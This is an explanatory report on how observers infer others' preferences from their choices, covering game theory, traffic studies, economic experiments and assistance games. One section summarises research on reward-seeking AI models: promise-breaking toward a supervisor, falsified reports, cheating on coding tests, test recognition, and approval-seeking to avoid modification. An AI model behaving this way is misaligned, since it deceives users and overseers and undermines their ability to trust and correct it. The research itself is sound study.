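times that largest payoff in some game, if there are at least 32 features and at least 4d rounds. In the game they use, the leader has d actions, and only one of them makes the follower slightly more likely to do what the leader wants. The leader has to find that action with about K/d tries for each.

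Quadrupling the number of rounds halves both the upper and lower bounds, so no algorithm can learn at a much faster rate than this one. The bounds differ by a factor of √d, though the paper also states a bound on the average loss that closes this gap. The lower bound is small in absolute terms, at about 0.2% of the largest payoff with 32 features and 3,200 rounds.

The length of the warm-up is a bigger worry. The guarantee requires a number of warm-up rounds that grows with exp(2ηS), where S is an upper limit on the length of the weights. This factor is about 7 when ηS is 1 and about 22,000 when ηS is 5. A very consistent partner rarely chooses a bad action, so it takes many rounds to find out how bad the action is.

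### Rangers and poachers

Bergerault and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulation of Lobéké National Park in Cameroon based on recorded elephant movements. The map has 25 squares and 23 accessible places. The rangers choose how often to use each of 23 patrol schedules, and a poacher then picks one of the accessible places. The poacher's payoff depends on the value of the place and on how much of the time the rangers cover it, and full coverage reduces the payoff by two thirds. The algorithm starts with value, coverage and their product as possible factors in the payoff, and has to learn their weights.

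The 23 places give 22 equations for three weights, but the rangers can estimate all three only if the patrols cover some places more than others. If coverage were equal everywhere, the 22 equations would reduce to one. The rangers could then learn how strongly the poacher preferred valuable places at that level of coverage, but not how much the patrols deterred the poacher.

Over 50 runs with up to 1,600 poacher choices, the algorithm roughly matched or beat every alternative. Some alternatives picked patrol policies at random, and others learned from responses to an expert's fixed policy. One of the latter used the rangers' actions as well as the poacher's, which gave it twice as many observations. The new algorithm's advantage was clearest when the rangers' aims changed afterwards, for example to give priority to certain places. This was tested on ten varied aims chosen from 500 random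 ones. For the original aim, the best method that learned from an expert's policy came much closer to matching the new algorithm. A warm-up of 50 rounds made little difference, even though the formula had looked worrying.

A simpler simulation shows why someone might never learn a partner's preferences without deliberate probing. The leader has many safe actions that yield 0.75 and reveal nothing about the follower. One other action yields 1 if the follower responds with b2, which happens 88% of the time. A leader who assumes that the follower is indifferent expects only 0.5 from this action, so sticks to the safe ones and never discovers the follower's preference. The algorithm quickly tried the informative action. Methods that chose policies at random took longer, and they fell further behind as the number of safe actions grew.

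The simulated followers obeyed the noisy choice rule exactly, and the algorithm knew their η, so these tests don't show how well it would work with real poachers. Rangers also only need to predict what poachers will do, but a Row who wants to please Q needs to know Q's payoffs. Probes of this kind can't reveal any part of those payoffs that depends only on Row's own action.

### Varying the environment

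Research on single agents had already found that observing an agent in one environment isn't enough to identify its rewards, but that observing it in several can be. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) consider an observer who sets tasks for a person. The person has a hidden reward between −1 and 1 for each state, and the observer can add a known reward to it. In each state, the person can stay or move to a reference state worth 0. If the observer adds −0.3 to a state and the person still stays, that state's hidden reward must be at least 0.3.

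The observer can halve the range of possible rewards for all the states at once with each task. Seven tasks are enough to find every hidden reward to within 0.01. This is much faster than the 1/√K rate, because the person never makes a mistake and the observer can design the tasks freely.

The known reward also solves the problem of scale, since it gives the observer something to measure the hidden rewards against. Row could do the same by offering the partner money to choose b2. Under the noisy choice rule, the partner chooses b1 and b2 equally often exactly when the payment is worth as much as the gain from b1, whatever η is. That payment measures the gain in pounds, though a pound may not be worth as much to the partner as to Row.

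The observer often can't choose the tasks, so Amin and colleagues also study a machine that faces arbitrary tasks and proposes how to do each one. The person demonstrates a better way only if the proposal is worse than the best by more than ε. With d unknown rewards, the machine needs at most on the order of d² log(d/ε) corrections, however many tasks it faces. It may never learn all the rewards. If the same task keeps coming up, for instance, the machine can copy the first demonstration without knowing the reasons for it. That is enough to serve the person, but a partner who wants to predict the person's behaviour in a new situation may need to know more about the rewards.

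Cao and colleagues study a single agent whose choices are noisy and affect its future situation. With 10 states and 4 actions, for example, there are 40 unknown rewards, but the agent's choice probabilities supply only 30 independent numbers. This leaves 10 rewards that could take any value, because a reward now and better prospects later can have the same effect on a choice. They show that observing the agent in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, identifies the rewards up to a constant. In a game, Row's policy is part of Column's environment, so Row can create a new environment by behaving differently.

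### Estimating concern in traffic

Drivers routinely have to judge how considerate other drivers are. Someone waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic, for example, wants to know whether the next car will slow down. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, describe a driver's concern for another by an angle φ. The driver maximises

cos φ × own reward + sin φ × the other driver's reward.

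Dividing by cos φ turns this into the familiar v1 + a·v2, where the concern weight a is tan φ. A driver with an angle of 0° is selfish, one with an angle of 45° weighs both drivers equally, and one with an angle of −45° is competitive and wants to do better than the other driver.

The method learns rewards and concern from separate encounters. Schwarting and colleagues first used inverse reinforcement learning on human driving data to estimate reward functions, which cover factors such as delay, comfort and distance between cars. For each new driver, the software takes these rewards as given, predicts the driver's path for a range of angles, and picks the angle that best fits the actual path.

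They tested this on 92 merges on US Highway 101, measuring the squared error in predicted positions. A game between selfish drivers had 0.95 times the error of a model without interaction between drivers. Giving each driver the best fixed angle reduced this ratio to 0.82, and updating the angle during the encounter reduced it to 0.75, about 20% lower than for the game between selfish drivers. Merging drivers also appeared more competitive than the drivers around them.

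Better predictions don't prove that the angle measures concern. The angle is the only parameter the software adjusts to the individual driver, so any difference between that driver's rewards and the assumed ones also affects the estimated angle. A driver who dislikes close calls more than average will brake early and look considerate.

*SocialDriveGen* (2025) makes two further objections. A single angle can fail to distinguish a selfish driver from a reckless one, who cares little about anybody's outcome, including their own. Drivers also can't usually see where others are trying to go, so their concern can realistically cover only things they can infer, such as the other driver's safety and comfort. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) still calculates an angle for each driver from moment to moment, using assumed formulas for the rewards.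 The reward to self includes the difference between the driver's speed and the average human speed, so a habitually slow driver could get the wrong angle.

Estimating each driver's rewards separately avoids some of these assumptions but runs into the identification problem. *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections* (Khakpour, Li and colleagues, 2026) fitted ten parameters to each of 819 vehicles at four intersections in Washington, D.C. The fitted model reproduced the vehicles' paths with an average error of 1 metre. For 96 vehicles kept out of the fitting, the model was given only the route and its error was 7.4 metres, still lower than that of the other models tested.

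The recordings did not identify two of the ten parameters, including the weight a driver puts on avoiding conflicts with crossing traffic. A likely reason is that the conflict term fades quickly with distance. When two cars are on course to pass 10 metres apart, the term is at 0.4% of its maximum, so cautious and bold drivers behave almost identically. In tighter simulated encounters, however, the same weight affected whether cars crashed. Khakpour and colleagues therefore chose both unidentified weights to meet targets for safety and comfort. Together with a stronger penalty for contact, this reduced the share of tight conflicts that ended in a collision from 43% to zero. Because the conflict weight was chosen to meet these targets, it doesn't measure how cautious the real drivers were.

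The same study compared three versions of its model, in which drivers respond to each other selfishly, plan independently, or cooperate. The selfish version was the most accurate, but only by about 0.3 metres, so ordinary traffic evidently contains little information about how much drivers care about each other.

Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko (2026), in *Inverse Learning in 2 × 2 Games*, estimated payoffs and consistency (η) together, using simulated drivers who each decide whether to wait or go. When the drivers acted without coordination, the noisy-response model predicted 72.6% of decisions correctly. Its accuracy was the same whether η was fixed at 1 for both drivers or estimated at 1 and 3, although the estimates matched the overall frequencies better. The share of correct predictions is therefore a poor measure of how consistent a driver is.

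In an abstract game of Chicken, the same model's average error in the payoff weights was 0.16 with 500 observations, 0.43 with 1,000 and 0.13 with 2,000. At 1,000 observations, its estimate of η also rose from 0.5 to 2. Aguirre Salazar and colleagues attribute the error to greater sensitivity to sampling noise when η is high. The confusion between scale and consistency may also have contributed, since smaller weights can offset a larger η.

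### What a probe costs

Bergerault and colleagues' guarantee covers the leader's final policy, not the leader's losses while learning. In the example where Row wants b1 and gives up 0.1 by playing a1, always playing a2 is the quickest way to tell P from Q. If the partner is P, Row loses nothing, because a2 is Row's best action anyway. If the partner is Q, Row loses 0.58 per round, or about 3.5 over six rounds. Row could instead play a1 and watch whether the partner chooses b1 73% or 95% of the time. This takes roughly two to three times as many rounds, but Row loses at most 0.1 in each. The most informative probe can therefore lose Row more than the information is worth, especially if the two won't meet often afterwards.

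Probing also requires the partner to know what Row is doing. Suppose Row has been mixing evenly and switches to a2 unannounced. Q will keep choosing b1 73% of the time until it notices, and Row will conclude that the partner is P. In a Stackelberg game, the leader's commitment prevents this mistake, but people and software agents often change their behaviour without announcing it.

A partner who realises that Row is testing them may respond with Row's future behaviour in mind, and may even deliberately mislead Row. If P wants Row to play a1, P can imitate Q by choosing b2 whenever Row tries a2. Each b2 reduces P's payoff by 1, which may be worthwhile if Row then plays a1 for a long time. The noisy choice rule does not account for this behaviour because it assumes that the partner considers only the current round.

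Some probes also hurt the partner. If two hunters have always hunted stag, one could test whether both hunting hare is also an equilibrium by hunting hare for a while and seeing what the other does. In the earlier Stag Hunt, each day of this lowers the first hunter's payoff by 1 and the second's by 2.2, as long as the second keeps hunting stag. Once the second hunter seriously doubts that the first will return to stag, he should switch to hare too. The first hunter then has the answer, but each gets 0 instead of 1, and returning to stag requires each to trust the other again.

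## Motives and beliefs that produce the same behaviour

The two hunters have both gone back to hare. They would rather hunt stag together, but neither trusts the other to join in. Someone who first meets them now could easily conclude that neither likes hunting stag. The methods of the last section require knowledge of what a player expects the partner to do. Without this knowledge, an observer cannot always tell a difference in expectations from a difference in tastes.

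Let w be what a hunter gets when both hunt stag, and p the probability, in that hunter's eyes, that the other will hunt stag. Hunting stag alone still gives −1.2 and hunting hare gives 0. The average payoff from stag is then

p·w − 1.2·(1 − p),

and the hunter does better with hare whenever this is negative. In the original game w is 1, so hare is better if p is below about 0.55. If w is −0.5, because the hunter dislikes stag hunting even in company, hare is better whatever p is.

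Occasional mistakes don't help the observer distinguish motives from beliefs here. A hunter with w = 1 and p = 0.5 expects to lose 0.1 by hunting stag, and so does a hunter with w = 0.02 and p = 0.9. Under the noisy choice rule with η = 1, both hunt hare about 52% of the time. But they need different things from a partner. If the first hunter's trust rises to 0.9, that hunter expects to gain 0.78 by hunting stag. The second hunter already trusts the partner, and would expect to gain only 0.02 even if certain that the partner would hunt stag.

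An observer could assume that the hunters' expectations are correct, as they are in a Nash equilibrium. Under that assumption, if both always hunt hare, p is 0 and hunting stag is worth −1.2 whatever w is, so the observer learns nothing about how much either hunter would enjoy hunting stag with the other.

### Asking people what they expect

Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, argues that economists should ask people to state their beliefs as probabilities instead of assuming what they believe. He illustrates the problem with the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed. Otherwise, neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half, and experimental economists have taken this as evidence that people care about fairness.

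Manski considers two kinds of proposer. A selfish one maximises their own average payoff, and a fair one maximises the average product of the two payoffs. Each kind may hold one of three beliefs. With $10 to divide, an optimist thinks that the chance of acceptance rises from 50% for an offer of nothing to 100% for an offer of $5. A cautious proposer thinks it rises from zero to 100% over the same range, and a pessimist thinks it reaches 100% only at $10. Their best offers are:

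| | Optimist | Cautious | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish proposer | $2.50 | $5 | $5 |
| Fair proposer | $5 | $5 | $6.67 |

Four of the six proposers offer an even split, and two of those four are selfish. If the observer also knows what the proposers believe, an optimist who offers $5 must be fair and a pessimist who offers $5 must be selfish. But both cautious proposers offer $5, whether fair or selfish. To tell them apart, the observer could take away the responder's right to refuse, which turns the ultimatum game into a dictator game. The selfish proposer would then give nothing and the fair one would give $5.

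Economists usually assume that people's expectations are correct, but Manski finds this implausible because people face the same problems of inference as the economists who study them. In a model of schooling decisions, he found that if young people ignore their own ability when they estimate what education will earn them, a researcher who assumes they consider it may wrongly conclude that they don't care about the earnings.

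Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest (2008), in *Measuring Inequity Aversion in a Heterogeneous Population*, applied the proposal to a large representative sample of the Dutch population. Their ultimatum game had 377 proposers and 335 responders. They asked roughly half of the proposers to estimate the chances that offers would be accepted, and the rest to estimate the chances that offers would be rejected. A model that used these answers predicted choices much better than one that assumed correct expectations, both in the data used to fit it and in new data.

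Evidence about people's beliefs can also show that some generosity is real. The review *From outcome-based to language-based preferences* (Capraro, Halpern and Perc, 2022) reports that several researchers found that proposers typically offer more than they think responders would require. A wish to avoid rejection can't easily explain the excess.

### Why a responder refuses

The responder's motives are also hard to infer. A responder who refuses low offers may dislike unfair treatment, or may want a reputation for refusing unfair offers so that later proposers will offer more (Clifton, 2021, *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings*).

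In Clifton's model, the proposer offers a share s of the money, and the responder regards anything below 0.4 as unfair. Accepting an unfair offer gives the responder s − F, where F measures the dislike of unfair treatment. Refusing it gives I, the value of the reputation that the refusal builds. So the responder accepts an unfair offer only if

s > F + I.

Past decisions can reveal the sum F + I but not its parts. Clifton compares two responders for whom the sum is 0.2:

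| | F | I | Accepts offers above | Accepts in a one-off game above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proud responder | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Strategic responder | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

Now a new proposer, who has watched the responder play any number of earlier games, makes a single offer. Both know that no games will follow, so the variable *I* no longer matters. The proposer has two offers worth considering, each slightly above one of the thresholds in the last column. Either responder would accept an offer of 0.15, which leaves the proposer 0.85. An offer of 0.05 leaves the proposer 0.95, but only the strategic responder would accept it.

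If the proposer initially thinks the two types are equally likely, the low offer is worth 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 on average. This is less than the 0.85 the proposer would keep by offering 0.15, which either type accepts, so the proposer offers 0.15. If the proposer starts out 90% sure that the responder is strategic, the low offer is worth 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. This is slightly more than 0.85, so the proposer offers 0.05. A proud responder refuses that offer, and neither player gets any money.

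Watching more of the earlier games would not have prevented this. Both types accept and refuse exactly the same offers in those games, so a proposer who starts out 90% sure of the responder's type is still 90% sure after watching a million games.

The failure depends heavily on the starting belief. The low offer is better only if the proposer is more than about 89.5% sure (0.85/0.95) that the responder is strategic. At 89%, the proposer would offer 0.15. At 90%, the low offer gains the proposer only 0.005 on average and carries a one in ten chance of getting nothing. Clifton acknowledges choosing a prior that favours a bad outcome.

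The restriction to two types matters too. Suppose the proposer considers every F between 0 and 0.2 equally likely. The chance that the responder accepts an offer s in this range is s/0.2, so the proposer's average payoff is (1 − s)·s/0.2. This payoff rises until s reaches 0.2, so the proposer offers 0.2 and every possible responder accepts.

The earlier games also show, without any prior, that an offer of 0.2 is safe, even though they don't reveal the responder's motive. If the responder accepted such offers when a reputation was at stake, they will accept them when it isn't. The proposer would get 0.8, which is at most 0.15 less than the best offer to either of Clifton's responders would have brought. The proposer risks rejection by relying on a guess about the motive to offer less than anyone has seen the responder accept.

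Clifton recommends choosing priors carefully and making sure that agents can reason about many models that fit the data equally well. The concern is that AI systems could end up in conflict because they misjudge each other. For instance, one side may mistake a real threat for a bluff. In such a case there may be no offer that past behaviour has shown to be safe.

Changing the setting would separate the motives. In a one-off game that nobody else will hear about, the strategic responder accepts an offer of 0.1 and the proud one refuses. A partly private game can also separate them. If halving the chance that others will hear about a refusal also halves I, the proud responder's threshold falls from 0.2 to 0.175 and the strategic responder's falls to 0.125, so only the strategic responder accepts an offer of 0.15. Doubling the fall in the threshold gives I, and subtracting I from the original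 threshold gives F.

The test works only if the responder believes that the setting has changed. A strategic responder who suspects that future proposers are watching will refuse the test offer too, and the refusal will appear to come from pride. Clifton points out that agents sometimes deliberately behave so that others can't identify their private information, and this is a problem for probing too.

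### Altruism, trust and reciprocity

Experimenters can control the setting more tightly than a partner usually can. Cox (2004), in *How to identify trust and reciprocity*, did so with what economists often call the trust game. Two strangers each get $10. The first can send any whole number of dollars to the second, and the experimenter triples it. The second can then return as much of the tripled money as they like. If both cared only about their own money, the second would return nothing, so the first would send nothing.

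People do send money, but the reason isn't obvious. The first mover may trust the second to return some of it, or may be glad to give someone $3 at a cost of $1. The second mover may return money to repay a kindness, or because they would have wanted to share it anyway.

Cox therefore ran two control games with different participants. In one, the second mover couldn't return anything, so first movers had no reason to send money except concern for the other person. In the other, the first mover made no decision. Each pair started with the amounts that a pair in the trust game had after the first move, so the second mover had the same money to share but no kindness to repay. These controls are somewhat like having each member of a couple divide things alone, which separates concern for the partner from bargaining power.

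| | Average sent | Average returned | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game | $5.97 | $4.94 | 32 |
| Only the first mover decides | $3.63 | — | 30 |
| Only the second mover decides | — | $2.06 | 32 |

On these averages, concern accounts for about 61% of the money sent, and trust accounts for the remaining $2.34. Concern accounts for about 42% of the money returned, and reciprocity accounts for the remaining $2.88. An observer who attributed all of the returned money to lasting concern for the first mover would greatly overestimate that concern.

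The second mover's concern weight, b in this report's notation, seems to depend on what the first mover has just done. Cox models reciprocity as preferences that become more altruistic towards someone who has been generous. A single value of b would then describe how someone treats a partner who has been kind to them, but not how they would treat the same partner otherwise.

The evidence for trust is stronger than the evidence for reciprocity. All three of Cox's statistical tests of the amounts sent gave p-values of 0.01. For the amounts returned, the comparison of averages gave 0.018, a rank-based test gave 0.061, and a test of the whole distribution gave 0.219. Drucker, Horn and colleagues (2026), in *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity*, repeated the experiment online with people in the United States. They replicated the result about trust but not the one about reciprocity, since second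 movers who had received the money automatically did not return significantly less than those whose partners had chosen to send it. Di Bartolomeo and Papa (2016), in *Trust and reciprocity*, found reciprocity with an extended version of the design, once they accounted for how unequal the two players were after the first move.

Subtracting one game from another also requires assumptions. Ashraf et al. (2006), in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness*, object that the comparison assumes the motives are additive, which they may not be. Four of the 30 first movers in Cox's control game sent all $10, and such people can't send more in the trust game, however much they trust their partner. One of Cox's referees suggested that fear of betrayal might make people send less in the trust game, in which case the difference would understate trust. Another doubted that people bring the same preferences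 to all three games, since each game may remind them of a different norm of fairness. Cox's design can't settle this, because it assumes stable preferences.

The same approach applies to refusals in the ultimatum game. Cox describes an experiment by Blount (1995) in which responders refused offers chosen by a random process less often than ordinary offers from a proposer. So even Clifton's F has at least two parts, a dislike of getting less and a resentment of the person who made the offer.

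### Giving at different prices

In a dictator game, the giver doesn't have to guess how the partner will respond, but a single gift is still consistent with more than one motive. Someone who splits $10 evenly may want equal payoffs, or may want the largest total and not care who gets it. In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) separated such motives by changing the price of giving. They asked 176 economics students to divide tokens between themselves and an anonymous other student. The tokens were often worth more to one student than to the other. Most students made eight such decisions, and the last group made eleven.

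With 40 tokens, for example, three types of people would pass on these numbers:

| | Worth 3 to self, 1 to other | Worth 1 to self, 3 to other |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0 | 0 |
| Wants equal payoffs | 30 | 10 |
| Wants the largest total | 0 | 40 |

Forty of the students were perfectly selfish, 25 always equalised the payoffs, and 11 always gave the tokens to whoever could get more for them. After Andreoni and Miller assigned the others to the nearest type, 47% of all the students were classed as selfish, 30% as wanting equal payoffs and 22% as wanting the largest total. On average, students passed 8 of the 40 tokens when a token was worth three times as much to themselves, and 12.8 when it was worth three times as much to the other person.

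Andreoni and Miller also checked whether any utility function could explain each student's choices. Under their criterion, the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP), someone who chose split A when they could have had B shouldn't choose B on another occasion when A would have left something to spare. The same applies to longer chains of choices. Only 18 students violated GARP or either of two related axioms, and only three did so seriously. The test was reasonably demanding, since 78% of simulated people who chose at random broke the axioms over eight decisions, and 95% over eleven.

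Some of the concern was unfriendly. In further decisions, students in the last group received a fixed division of tokens and chose how much each token would be worth, from 0 to 10 cents. A student with 10 tokens whose partner had 130 could earn $1 by choosing 10 cents, but the partner would then earn $13. Andreoni and Miller found that 23% of students had preferences that could lead them to give up some of their own money to reduce what their partner got.

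These results show that giving can be consistent within one kind of game, but there is good evidence that the same utility function often doesn't apply elsewhere. Capraro and colleagues describe an experiment by List (2007) in which one person had $10 and another had $5. When the first person could give up to $5, about 70% gave something, and many gave $2.50. When they could also take $1 from the other person, only 20% took it, but the peak at $2.50 disappeared and the most common choice was to give nothing. Someone who prefers giving $2.50 to giving nothing should still prefer it when offered a third option they don't use.

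The wording of the instructions can also affect choices. Capraro and colleagues report that responders in the ultimatum game are more likely to turn down an offer when the instructions call this "rejecting the proposer's offer" than when they call it "reducing the proposer's payoff". The money is the same in both versions, so F can't depend only on the money. Anyone who measures a partner's concern in one setting and uses it in another has to consider how the partner will see the new setting.

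### How people read each other's choices

In *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017) tested whether people infer each other's preferences by reversing a model of how choices come about, working backwards from a choice to the preferences that would make it likely. Participants ranked 47 choices that other people had made by how strongly each suggested that the person who made it liked a particular item. The rankings agreed with the predictions of a model that works this way.

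Such a model takes the rejected options into account. Suppose that Dan either likes Thai food (a payoff of 1) or doesn't (0), that all other food gives him 0, and that η is 1. If he picks the Thai restaurant over one alternative, an observer who started at even odds should be 59% sure that he likes Thai food. If he picks it over five alternatives, the observer should be 68% sure, because someone who didn't care would rarely have picked it. If the Thai restaurant is also the cheapest, his choice is weaker evidence.

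Jern and colleagues' result shows that people infer preferences systematically, but it doesn't show that their inferences are correct. These inferences also go wrong if the observer misjudges what the other person knew. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman make this point about machine learning systems that infer preferences by assuming that people choose nearly optimally, when people often have false beliefs. If Dan walks past a Thai restaurant that he wrongly believes is closed and eats French food instead, an observer who thinks he knew it was open will conclude that he prefers French food.

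Dan's agreement to French food was harder for Joan to interpret, because she would have had to consider both what he liked and what he believed she liked.

### Models that learn to please a grader

Developers of AI models face the same difficulty when they want to know whose preferences a model is trying to satisfy. In reinforcement learning, a grader, usually automated, scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model that tries to do what its users want behaves identically to one that tries to get high scores, as long as the grader rewards what users want.

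Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, separate the two by changing what a model believes. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, train a model further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and style guides. In one version of the documents, the grader prefers one of two equivalent ways of writing a piece of code, and users prefer the other. A second copy of the model learns the reverse. The measure is

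grader gap = (how often the first copy uses a style that it thinks the grader likes and users dislike) − (how often the second copy uses that style when it thinks the opposite).

A model that follows the grader has a positive gap, and one that follows the users has a negative gap.

Changing only the belief about the grader would not have been enough, because a model that learns that the grader likes a style may infer that users like it too and adopt it for their sake. Højmark and colleagues saw this in early experiments with a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership. When the model learned from the documents that EU law favoured a style, it reasoned that the leadership must support EU law, so it adopted the style. Putting the two parties in direct conflict rules out this explanation.

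Stating the preferences in the prompt would be simpler, but the model might not believe them or might realise it is being tested. In one case, GPT-5.5 treated the contrast as a test and wrote its code in the users' preferred style.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure correctly identified whom each model had learned to please. For the model trained to please the grader, the gap between grader and users was 81 percentage points. The method failed the check for the model trained to please users on three other sets of tasks, where that model scored as leaning slightly towards the grader. The researchers plausibly attribute this to weak training and to the original model's leaning towards the grader.

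They then studied four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. Their choices in conflicts between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less.

Another test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could complete its task only by breaking the promise. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, or the reverse.

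| | Breaks promise if grader rewards finishing | Breaks promise if grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of o3 | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late version of o3 | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 87% is close to the late version's rate before it saw the documents. Someone who saw only the 9% would have thought the model honest, but its honesty depended largely on what it believed the grader would reward. The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports.

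Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that had learned to cheat on coding tests while being trained by Redwood Research. For one model, the average grader gap on one style choice was 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without this training. For the other, it was 15 points, compared with 2.

The o3 evidence comes from a single training run. Differences between the invented documents could also bias a measurement towards one party, but they wouldn't explain why the gap grew during training. A gap near zero could mean either that the model doesn't care about the grader or that it failed to recall the documents while working.

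A positive grader gap also doesn't show why a model seeks the grader's approval. The model may value approval for its own sake, or may seek it to avoid modification and protect some other goal. Both kinds of model have a positive gap, just as Clifton's two responders both refuse low offers. The second kind would lose its reason to please the grader once the grader could no longer affect it, much as the strategic responder stops refusing most low offers when it has no reputation to build.

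## Being told a partner's preferences

A proposer who can't tell a proud responder from a strategic one would learn little by asking, because a strategic responder gets better offers by claiming to be proud. Asking works best when both parties want the same thing, and even then it may take some effort to communicate the answer.

### Teaching a willing helper

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) describes a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the person's payoff, but only the person knows θ, the parameter that describes what the person wants. The robot doesn't adopt the person's wants as its own. If the person wants coffee, the robot should fetch it for them, not want coffee itself. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person acts as if alone, whereas in this game the person knows that the robot is watching and will help.

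In one example, a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The person goes first and makes two items. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. At the start, the robot considers every value of θ equally likely.

Suppose that θ is 0.49, so the person likes staples very slightly better.

| Person makes | Worth | Robot's average estimate of θ | Robot makes | Worth | Total |
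|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 0.25 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 0.5 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

A person acting alone would make two staples. If the robot is watching, two staples would suggest a strong preference for staples, so the person does better to make one of each, even though that is worth 0.02 less. The same choice is best for any θ between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. A person acting alone would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5, so a robot that assumed she was acting alone would conclude that θ is 0.5. This mistake does no harm here, because making 50 of each is right across the whole range, but it could matter if the robot later had to make a finer decision.

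Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a person steering a robot around a grid to show it which places were valuable. The most rewarding route went straight to the best place and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest. Routes chosen for teaching visited other good places too, and robots that saw them did better afterwards. The robot learned most when it expected the person to be fairly consistent but not perfect (a moderate η in the noisy choice rule).

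The best pair of strategies assumes that the two agreed beforehand on how to act and how to interpret each other. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave open how two independent agents would arrive at matching strategies. Later work has mostly tried to make the calculation manageable. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) drew on cognitive models, and *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) solved larger games, including a cooking task in which a person who taught through her actions got more from the robot than standard inverse reinforcement learning allowed. According to *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), full solutions still take too long for a robot to compute while it is working. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies pairs who meet repeatedly, start without a common language and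 must cope with changes in what the person wants. Its algorithms are fast but guarantee only close to a fixed fraction of what the best joint policy would have earned.

### When the speaker wants a little more

Economists call a statement cheap talk if making it has no direct effect on the speaker's payoff and nobody can check it. Suppose Dan is moving house and needs between 0 and 10 hours of help, with every amount equally likely. Only Dan knows how much he needs. Joan wants to give exactly that much help, and Dan would like one hour more. Each person's loss is the square of the difference between the hours Joan gives and the hours that person wants her to give.

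If Joan believed whatever Dan said, he would add an hour. If she subtracted an hour to allow for this, he would add two. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) proved that in equilibrium a speaker like Dan reveals only a range. Here he can convey at most whether he needs more or less than 3 hours. Joan gives 1.5 hours if he says "a little" and 6.5 if he says "a lot". If Dan needs exactly 3 hours, he would like 4, which is 2.5 away from both amounts, so he has no reason to prefer either message. If he needs less than 3, he prefers to say "a little", and if he needs more, "a lot".

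If Dan wanted only half an hour extra, he could credibly distinguish three ranges, with borders at about 1.3 and 4.7 hours. If he wanted 2.5 hours extra or more, Joan could learn nothing from what he said. The main lesson of Crawford and Sobel's model is that people can communicate more precisely when their interests are closer.

The vagueness hurts Dan too. If he always told the truth and Joan believed him, her loss would be 0 and his would be 1. With two messages, her loss averages about 3.1 and his about 4.1. Dan would commit in advance to telling the truth if he could, but once he knows how many hours he needs, he is tempted to add an hour.

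Joan may also learn nothing from what Dan says. If she ignores him, he has no reason to choose his words with care, and if his words mean nothing, she is right to ignore them. The two-message outcome therefore depends on both of them expecting it.

Some statements are credible even from a speaker with a strong bias. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024) gives an example from Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller has two goods and wants a customer to buy either one. The customer would not believe a claim that both are excellent. But the seller has no reason to lie about which is better, and telling the customer raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Joan may likewise believe Dan about whether he would rather have help with packing or with driving, even if she discounts what he says about the hours.

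### Exaggerating in a bargain

Suppose two people let an arbitrator divide 100 units between them. The arbitrator asks each for a utility function and picks the division with the highest product of the two reported utilities, which is the rule John Nash proposed for bargaining. If they fail to agree, neither gets anything. Person 1's utility equals the number of units person 1 receives, and person 2's utility is the square root of the number person 2 receives.

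If both are honest, the arbitrator maximises

(100 − x2) × √x2,

which gives person 2 about 33 units. If person 2 claims to have a linear utility function too, the arbitrator maximises (100 − x2) × x2 and gives each of them 50. The lie raises person 2's true utility from about 5.8 to 7.1.

A choice involving risk could expose this lie, but a choice between guaranteed amounts could not, because both functions rank more units above fewer. A person with the square-root function would be as happy with a guaranteed 25 units as with an even chance of 100 or nothing, while a person with a linear function would need a guaranteed 50. If the arbitrator offered person 2 a real choice between that gamble and a guaranteed 40 units, person 2 would have to take the gamble to stay consistent with the lie, despite preferring the 40 units.

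Person 2 could get 67 units by reporting the square of the amount, if the arbitrator allowed it. The standard result rules this out by assuming that reported functions are concave, meaning that each extra unit is worth no more than the one before. Under Nash's rule, each person then does best to report the least concave function that fits their ranking, whatever the other person reports. *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002) credits this result to Kannai and to Crawford and Varian's *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining* (1979). With a single good, the result implies that everyone reports a straight line and gets an equal share, so the arbitrator learns nothing.

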